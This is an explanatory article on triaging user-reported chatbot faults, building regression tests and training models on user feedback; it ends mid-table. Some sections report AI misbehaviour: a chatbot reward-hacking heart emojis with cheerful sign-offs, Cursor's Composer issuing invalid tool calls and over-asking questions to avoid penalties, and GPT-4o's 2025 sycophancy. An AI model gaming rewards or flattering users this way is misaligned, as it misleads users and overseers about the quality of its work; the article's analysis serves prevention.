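Researchers who report flaws have a reason to exaggerate, since bounties usually rise with severity. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. People who report harm may understate it, because they earn nothing from a high rating and may not know how much a wrong answer harmed them.

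### A common fault against a graver one

Suppose the benefits chatbot has 5 million conversations a week. In one week, 40 people report that it directs claimants to an out-of-date form. The office rejects the old form, and each claimant who submitted it spends an hour filling in the new one.

The team grades a random sample of 2,000 conversations from that week and finds the fault in 6 of them, or 0.3%. At that rate, there would be about 15,000 cases in the week, or one report for every 375 cases. Because 6 is a small number, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 0.65%, which is 5,000 to 32,500 cases, or one report for every 125 to 810 cases.

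In the same week, a support worker reports that the chatbot told a woman to enter her new address in an online account she still shared with the violent partner she had left. He could have read it there. A random sample is almost useless for a fault this rare. If it happened 20 times a week, the team would have to read about 750,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding one case. Multiplying the one report by 375 wouldn't give a reliable count either, because people report different faults at different rates.

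The team can instead search the logs for conversations that mention both violence and a change of address. It finds 400, reads them all and counts 20 cases. The true number could be higher, since some people won't mention the violence.

A common way to rank faults is to multiply severity by the number of cases. The result depends on how the team numbers its severity levels:

| Fault | Cases a week | Score if the levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Score if the levels are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 |
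|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date form (low) | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Address in a shared account (critical) | 20 | 80 | 20,000 |

Severity levels are ordinal, so critical is worse than low but not by any particular amount. Two sets of numbers can put the levels in the same order and still rank the faults differently. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms, treats severity as ordinal.

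The form wastes about 15,000 hours of claimants' time a week, which is serious. But to express both harms in the same unit, someone would have to decide how many lost hours are as bad as a violent man finding his former partner. Multiplying two numbers only hides that moral judgement. The office also can't undo an assault, whereas it can accept late forms and apologise.

Putting severity first is safer. The team would add a temporary safeguard for every critical fault, however rare, and rank equally severe faults by number of cases. But if it followed this rule strictly, it might never get to the form, because new critical reports could keep arriving. So it should reserve some staff time for common faults and make quick repairs straight away. Correcting a link takes minutes, so here the team could deal with both faults on the same day.

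### Choosing a fix

The team can change the model, the software around it or the way people use it. The speeds below are typical and vary between organisations:

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) | Hours | Every conversation in one product | Unrelated answers may change, and the model may not always obey |
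| Add a filter that checks questions or answers | Days or weeks | The cases it recognises | It blocks some good answers and misses some bad ones |
| Add a test that can block release | Days | Future versions only | It may delay a useful update |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Every product that uses the new version | Other behaviour may get worse |
| Roll back to the previous version | Hours, if that version is still available | Everyone who has the new version | Old faults return and improvements disappear |
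| Restrict a use | Hours | Everyone who wants to use the system in that way | People lose help and may get worse advice elsewhere |
| Correct the documentation | Hours | Only people who read it | The system's behaviour stays the same, and users may get the blame |

The right fix depends on the cause. If the chatbot took the old form from a page on the office's website, correcting that page helps the page's readers as well as the chatbot's users. If the model learned about the old form in training, the team can name the new one in the system prompt. Rolling back helps only if the fault arrived with a recent update, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. The team can check this by asking the previous version the same question.

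For the address fault, the team could start by restricting the chatbot's use. When a claimant mentions violence, the chatbot would give them the number of a trained adviser instead of advising on changes of address. This wouldn't help claimants who don't mention violence, so the team might also add a filter that checks the chatbot's answers.

Filters for rare faults can block far more good answers than bad ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. If it checks all 5 million conversations, it stops 18 of the 20 dangerous answers and blocks about 50,000 good ones. Limiting it to the 20,000 weekly conversations about changing an address still stops 18 but blocks only about 200 good ones.

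Large developers run many filters at once. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, which are specially prompted or trained versions of Claude that monitor conversations for users' breaches of Anthropic's rules. Each classifier covers a particular type of harm. A filter for wrong benefits advice would also need access to the benefits rules.

Correcting the documentation alone is the weakest fix. New York's chatbot carried a warning not to rely on its answers, but it kept giving wrong ones. Documentation is more useful to deployers, who can avoid uses the developer has warned them about.

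### Turning a report into a permanent test

A fault can return when the developer retrains the model or someone edits the system prompt. To prevent this, the team can turn the support worker's report into a test that every new version has to pass:

1. Save the claimant's original question, without names or other personal details.
2. Write down what a correct answer must contain. Here, it must warn the claimant not to enter the new address in a shared account, and give the adviser's number.
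3. Run the question repeatedly on the faulty version. If the answers always pass, the test doesn't capture the fault.
4. Write 20 versions of the question, including some in other dialects and some that only hint at violence. Hide a few from the people making the fix, so that they can't tailor it to those wordings.
5. Add ordinary questions about moving house, which the chatbot should still answer normally.
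6. After the fix, run each of the 20 versions 15 times. If all 300 answers pass, the failure rate on questions like these is probably below 1%.
7. Add the test to the set that can block a release. Record the rule it depends on, so that someone updates the test when the rule changes.

The team must also decide how many failures should block a release. A new version that fails once in 1,000 tries has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tries. Delaying the release is reasonable if the fault could get someone killed, but the team might accept a few failures for the out-of-date form.

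People can't grade thousands of answers before every release, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that the judge's verdict depends on the question it is asked. They had models revise bad answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller one did so in 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which of the two revisions was better, allowing ties. It chose the corrected one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

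These percentages are uncertain because the researchers also used a language model to determine which revisions had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was strong, at 0.81, on answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose. For those answers, the judge chose the corrected revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. The problem therefore exists, but the percentages for real conversations may overstate it.

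A team should therefore ask the judge whether the answer warns the claimant about the shared account, rather than rely on asking which version is better. People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions.

A fix may pass its test but leave a similar fault elsewhere in the system. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to look for omissions in it and for similar mistakes elsewhere. The benefits team could likewise check where else the chatbot might reveal a claimant's whereabouts, such as in advice about changing a phone number or a child's school.

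### Replying to reporters

The first reply should come from a person and include a reference number and the date of the next message. The last should report what the team found, what it changed and what the reporter can do if they disagree. The support worker might receive this:

> You told us on 3 March that our chatbot advised a client to put her new address in a shared account. We got the same advice in 7 of 20 tries. Since 4 March the chatbot has sent people in her position to a trained adviser instead. We are phoning the others we know were affected. If you see this again, please reply to this message.

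If the team can't reproduce a fault, it should tell the reporter how many times it tried and on which version, because the reporter may be able to supply a missing detail. If the fix will take months, giving the reporter a date is better than not replying. For a security flaw, the team may have to leave out technical details until the fix is ready.

All 40 people who reported the out-of-date form should hear the outcome, which is possible only if staff kept the reporters' contact details when merging the reports. But those replies would reach only 40 of about 15,000 people. The office can find many of the others through the forms it rejected, then accept the old version or offer them help with the new one.

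Companies often avoid committing to a date for replying. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* promises a reply "as soon as we can" to users who think the company wrongly closed their account. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* says the company aims to answer users' queries "in a timely and proportionate manner". Nobody can tell when such a reply is late. Anthropic's limit of three business days for acknowledging security reports is easier to check.

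### Judging the process from outside

Five measures show most of what an outsider needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Median time until a person replies | Automatic replies make it look instant |
| Share reproduced | Faults reproduced, divided by faults reported | Careless testing lowers it, and so do poor reports |
| Share fixed | Faults fixed, divided by faults reported | Staff may count a new warning as a fix |
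| Recurrence | Fixed faults that return within six months, divided by faults fixed | It looks low if nobody retests |
| Reporters told the outcome | Reporters who learn what the team decided and why, divided by all reporters | Staff may count a notice that the case is closed |

Each percentage depends on what the organisation divides by. Suppose people report 200 different faults, and the team reproduces 80 and fixes 60, of which 15 return. The team could advertise that it fixed 75% of the faults it reproduced, but it fixed only 30% of those reported, and 22.5% permanently. The percentage depends just as much on how the organisation defines what it counts. Of the 45 reports that curl received from Anthropic's scanner, 11% were valid if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real problem does.

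NIST also suggests measuring how many people give feedback and how many know that they can, under its item on feedback, MEASURE 3.3 (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*). Without these counts, an organization could see excellent results for 12 reporters and not notice that hardly anyone else has heard of the process.

No large developer appears to publish all five measures for reports of faults in its models. The closest figures concern closed accounts and illegal content, not what happened when someone reported a wrong answer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4%, according to its *Platform Security*. The rise could mean that Anthropic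 bans more people by mistake or that it reviews appeals more carefully.

OpenAI publishes how long it takes to act on notices of illegal content, as EU law requires, but the figure for a broad category can differ greatly from the time a typical notice takes. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that this figure is the median of the medians for the category's subcategories, regardless of how many notices each contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices and a median of 2 hours, another has 10 notices and a median of 50 hours, and a third has 5 notices and a median of 90 hours. The published figure would be 50 hours, although OpenAI would have dealt with about half of all the notices within 2 hours. The figure could also be low even if OpenAI were slow to act on the most common type of notice.

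Outsiders can test the process when no figures are published. A welfare charity could report ten real, reproducible faults to the benefits office over a few months, some through the public form and some through a claimant's account. It would record when a person replied and whether the reply gave an outcome, then try the same questions again after 30 and 90 days. Ten reports allow only a rough judgement, because even if all ten received an outcome, the true share could be as low as about 74%. Still, the charity would have enough evidence to complain if none of them did.

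## Training models on user feedback

A new instruction or filter corrects one product. To change how a model answers in every product, the developer has to train it by making particular responses, or particular words, more or less likely. A complaint has to be turned into a training signal before it can do this. For example, a claimant who writes "No, the deadline is the middle of May" only rejects the benefits chatbot's last answer. Developers mostly get a training signal from such messages by building pairs of answers, fitting a reward model, or learning directly from the user's next message.

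### Preference pairs

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures how much each answer's likelihood has changed relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

Users who choose between two answers shown side by side identify both a better and a worse answer, but a thumbs-down identifies only a worse one. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain the better answer by showing the current model the conversation, including the user's complaint, and asking it to improve on its response. They generate new better answers in each round of training, so these improve along with the model. The method suits the available data because users complain more than they praise. In a set of 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT,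 software found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe a more selective version called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI):

1. A language model sorts users' messages. In WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of messages repeated a request with some feedback, and 1.25% praised the answer.
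2. The model in training rewrites each answer that drew feedback, with the feedback in view.
3. A reward model scores both answers. If the rewritten one scores lower, the researchers discard the pair.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO. It also reads a "persona", a short summary of what this user has preferred in past conversations.

When a request drew no feedback, Jin and colleagues have the model write 64 answers. A reward model given the persona then picks the best and worst as the preference pair.

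An answer rewritten using the claimant's correction would give the middle of May as the deadline. If she is mistaken, training on the pair teaches the model her mistake, and a reward model without information about the benefits rules won't detect the error.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from past judgements to predict how users would judge answers that nobody has rated. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one on the heart emojis that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more strongly associated with people still using the chatbot in their second week.

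Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of answers. The researchers collected a million answers, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set, and trained a small reward model to predict which answers had received one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who like an answer probably don't react to it. The model learned to give justified refusals lower scores because users rarely send hearts in response to them.

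Before training with these scores, Han and colleagues checked them against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They ran each version on the same 10,000 prompts and compared its average score with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so a developer could use the scores to predict before release whether a new version will earn more hearts, though more hearts don't necessarily mean better answers.

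During training, a larger model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Separate reward models, fitted to experts' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers trained three models, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested them on live users. Compared with the model trained with a weight of 0, the 0.1 model received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 model received 28% more. If the starting rate was 0.1%, a 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100.

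Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both models, and the tone became more cheerful. Putting too much weight on hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, so a warm goodbye earns points whatever came before it. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

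Users' written reactions, like emojis, can serve as the judgements. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real users' reactions, and these models outperformed some conventional reward models with 70 billion parameters.

### Learning directly from the next message

A preference pair doesn't show which words made the worse answer worse, and a reward model usually gives a whole answer a single score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message to assess each word of the answer. The method works because a model can often correct an answer after reading the user's complaint.

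The model answers as usual, and the user replies. Software then adds the reply to the original prompt, labelled as a future message. It calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer it actually gave. If a token has become much less likely, the user probably objected to it, and training makes the model less likely to write it next time, when there is no complaint to read. The formula is:

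Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

- x is the conversation up to and including the user's request.
- y is the model's answer, yᵢ is the token at position i, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it.
- o is the user's next message.
- π(yᵢ | …) is the probability that the model gives to token yᵢ after reading everything to the right of the bar.
- log is the natural logarithm, which is positive if the ratio is above 1 and negative if it is below 1.
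- Aᵢ is the token's "advantage". Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and larger values have more effect.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might look like this:

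| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Training strongly discourages the comma and hardly changes the rest. The word "water" has a small advantage because the sentence has to continue once the comma is there. If the user's next message is about something else, such as a sum, the advantages are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

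This method needs no rewritten answer or reward model, but it adjusts only the tokens that the model wrote. If the benefits chatbot always gives a deadline in June, training can make "June" less likely but can't reinforce "May", because the chatbot never writes it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found a similar limit. When a model failed at every attempt, training on its own answers barely helped, whereas a method that didn't rely on those answers still helped a good deal.

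Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

### Does natural feedback help?

Researchers disagree about how much models improve when trained on what users write in ordinary conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, found that this training helped with short questions but not with longer, harder ones.

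They collected answers that users had criticised and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements. It wrote one set from the original request alone and another with the user's criticism in view. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate each set. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench, with GPT-4 as the grader. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of chats by visitors to Chatbot Arena:

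| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long requests. Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it scored on WildBench before training. Mistral, which scored −19 before training, still did far better afterward because it was trained to copy a stronger model.

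One possible explanation is that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. For example, a claimant who asks for one date might get a page of eligibility rules because earlier users had wanted them.

The data was also noisy. The researchers' feedback-detection software found only 36% of the messages that human labelers had marked as containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was unreliable too, because some users praised the model for breaking its own rules.

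Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the grading instead. Their LLM judge often preferred the unrepaired answer, although feedback had raised repair rates on real conversations by 19 percentage points for the large model and 27 for the small one. On answers the researchers had deliberately damaged, even telling the models only that something was wrong raised the repair rate by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Giving them the correction raised it by 9 and 32 points, respectively.

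The judge seems to have trouble with the same faults that models can't repair without feedback. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time for faults it could fix without feedback, but 72% of the time for faults it couldn't.

Liu and colleagues' own figures partly support this. They had a reward model compare replacements written with and without feedback. It preferred the ones written with feedback 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% when also given what the user had said. A grader without information about what the user wanted will miss some improvements. But 48% is still less than half, and poor grading doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 saw gains on one test and losses on the other.

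Don-Yehiya and colleagues' repair rates for real conversations are uncertain because the model that counted the repairs agreed only weakly with human checkers (kappa 0.24). If the model and the checkers had each labelled 80% of answers as repaired, that kappa would mean they disagreed on about one answer in four. Errors this common could produce much of the large model's 19-point gain if they favoured the answers written with feedback. Such a bias is plausible because the model checked each answer against the same feedback, and an answer that echoes a complaint can look like a repair.

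The deliberately damaged answers are better evidence because agreement with people was strong on them. Feedback raised the large model's repair rate on these answers from 86% to 96%. Feedback therefore very probably helps models repair answers, but the size of the benefit in real conversations is uncertain.

The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the feedback to use in revising an answer, but did not train them. Without training, a chatbot that corrects a deadline after one claimant supplies the right date can still give the next claimant the wrong one.

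Other training experiments have gone better than Liu and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues raised WildBench scores from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained on pairs of answers in which the criticised answer was the worse one, whereas Liu and colleagues' main method only trained the model to imitate the replacement answers.

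Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 14,000 conversations, and it improved on all five measures by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, but its score on hard maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Training on conversations picked at random, rather than selected for feedback, gave smaller gains.

Jin and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the feedback. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge each model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones. With personas, the untrained model won 31.3% of comparisons. It won 47.3% after training on answers rewritten without feedback and 54.9% after training on answers rewritten with it, so about a third of the total gain came from the feedback. Filtering the rewritten answers mattered even more, because training gained only 2.5 points when the researchers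 kept them all.

Feedback can probably help with harder requests too, if training contrasts good answers with bad ones and leaves out poor rewrites. But these experiments used small open models and relied heavily on other models' grades, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

### When to ignore a reaction

Some user reactions shouldn't become training data. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small model that shopped for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Its score on new shopping tasks started at about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score rose and then fell.

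Kongsilp then had a separate small model score the users' reactions. An early version gave polite messages high scores even when the assistant had failed. One shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the model gave this message its highest score. After learning from such reactions on the first night, three of the five shopping assistants in that trial almost stopped buying anything.

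The next version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The assistant learns nothing from reactions that aren't, such as silence, sarcasm, "I guess that'll do" or thanks for trying. The software mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five assistants that used this version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

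Because of this strictness, the four surviving assistants learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge knew the true outcome. For reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of the attempts they had learned from were correct.

Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help if users don't know whether the assistant did what they asked. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see the company's database and sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it hadn't made. About 80% of the conversations the software accepted for training were failures, and training on them lowered the share of tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested from 23% to 4%. Training that model on true outcomes instead also lowered its overall score, to 13%, possibly because about three-quarters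 of the successful examples came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the others.

These models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less fragile. The shopping assistants also learned little more than to complete a purchase. But Kongsilp's advice to trust a verdict only when the user can check the result applies directly to the benefits chatbot. A claimant who thanks the chatbot for a deadline usually can't tell whether the deadline is right. The team could leave those thanks out of the training data and wait to see whether the office accepts the form.

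AI agents can also get worse when they train repeatedly on their own work. *ReSAIL* (2026) tries to prevent this by focusing on the steps where the extra information would most change the agent's next action.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor can see more of the outcome than a benefits office can, because the programmers who use its tool either keep the code or change it. It first trained on live reactions with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

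0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises Tab's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can produce a new version as often as every five hours:

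1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts these responses into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens.
2. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
4. If the results are good, users get the new version, and the cycle starts again.

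Cursor trains on feedback from real users because a person is harder to simulate than a computer. The short training cycle matters because rewards are based on the behaviour of the version that did the work. Training on rewards from last month's model might correct faults that the current one no longer has, and is more likely to push a behaviour too far.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Reactions from real users are better evidence than another model's grades, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. The first measure can also include edits with bugs that nobody has noticed.

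Composer also learned two ways to earn reward during training without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earned 1 and failure −1, for example, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor removed this advantage by counting invalid calls as failures.

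The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing. While monitoring Composer, Cursor noticed that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing. Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, but this did no harm because the programmer could keep typing, whereas someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if it makes no edits.

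Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because users object when their work isn't done. This is true only of failures that users notice. If the benefits office trained its chatbot every five hours, the chatbot would be trained on claimants' thanks for a wrong deadline weeks before the first claimant discovered the mistake.

### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one person

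A corrected deadline should reach every claimant, but a request for a shorter answer may suit only the person who made it. One message can contain both. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and ask how each part relates to the original request:

- A "Fix" is something that every good answer to the request needs, such as a correct fact or a length limit that the user had already set.
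- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy with cooking. An answer without it could still be good.
- A "Null" gives no reliable lesson about the original request. It might be unclear, contradict the request or ask for something new, such as a poem.

In real conversations, one of the models used classified 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. A developer that trained a model's default behaviour on all of these parts would mostly teach it things that not everyone needs.

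Li and colleagues instead train two small add-ons to the same model. One learns the fixes and writes the default answer. The other reads that answer and decides whether a refinement would suit the request. In every test, it changed fewer than 20% of the answers.

Separating fixes from refinements helped a little. The model scored 69.7% on a test of following instructions when the two were separate, and 67.6% when the researchers trained the default answer on both. The score fell to 57.6% when they trained the second add-on without any examples of answers that needed no change.

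Both add-ons still work the same way for every user, so each person's preferences have to be stored separately. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted full explanations, and 36% wanted short ones. If the benefits chatbot learned one style from figures like these, it would write for experts, and the claimants who most need plain language would get answers they couldn't use.

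A developer can keep a written summary of each person's preferences, as Jin and colleagues do, or train a separate version of the model for each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the second approach with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. In another trial, they reversed a simulated user's preferences partway through, and the model soon adapted.

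*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches by keeping a revisable list of guesses about the user and training the model to act on them. A written summary lets the user read the guesses and delete any that are wrong.

The benefits team could sort messages like this:

| What the user writes | What it should change |
|---|---|
| "The deadline is the middle of May." | Everyone's answer, after staff have checked the date |
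| "You didn't say which form I need." | Everyone's answer |
| "Can you explain that more simply?" | This user's later answers |
| "I'm asking for my mother, who lives in Scotland." | The rest of this conversation |
| "Thanks for trying." | Nothing |
| "Now write a letter to my landlord." | Nothing, because it is a new request |

When many people ask for the same change, that may point to a fault in the chatbot rather than just a preference. If hundreds of claimants want a simpler explanation of one rule, the team should probably rewrite the default answer and test it. But preferences should affect only how the chatbot explains the rules, so it should still tell claimants that their savings count against them, even if they dislike hearing it.

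## When user approval misleads

Some claimants will press thumbs-down on a correct answer because they dislike learning that their savings rule out a benefit. Training on enough ratings like these can make a model sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI released a model with this fault in April 2025, although its test results had looked good.

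### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

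OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some of the experts who try out each new model said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

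| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, writes that it "improved both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposes a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replies that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
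| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning everyone to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account. |

The previous version, from late March, also flattered people. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in flattery.

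OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its account of 2 May more cautiously called the findings an early assessment. It said that each change in the update might have contributed, and that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no results from retraining the model with one change left out at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

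### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI made a series of promises in the two accounts. Its later publications show progress on some of them:

- It promised better offline evaluations and A/B tests, including a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from such a test.
- It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It doesn't appear to have published a case in which either happened.
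- It promised an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but partners trying out a product for work may not notice what an ordinary user would.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, including the default for free users.
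- It promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and the public more influence over its default behaviour. Users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth, and OpenAI ran its public consultation on the Model Spec later in 2025.
- It promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in training. It doesn't appear to have published how it measures this or what weight it uses.

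The clearest progress is on sycophancy. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users. If the same grader produced the training signal and the test results, some of this gain could come from the model learning to be sycophantic in ways the grader misses. In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluations after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

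The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How approval can outweigh accuracy

Suppose a claimant asks the benefits chatbot to check an appeal letter that has no chance of succeeding. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal, which measures accuracy and usefulness, and 0.5 on predicted user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

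candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one third. Above that, training favours flattery:

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
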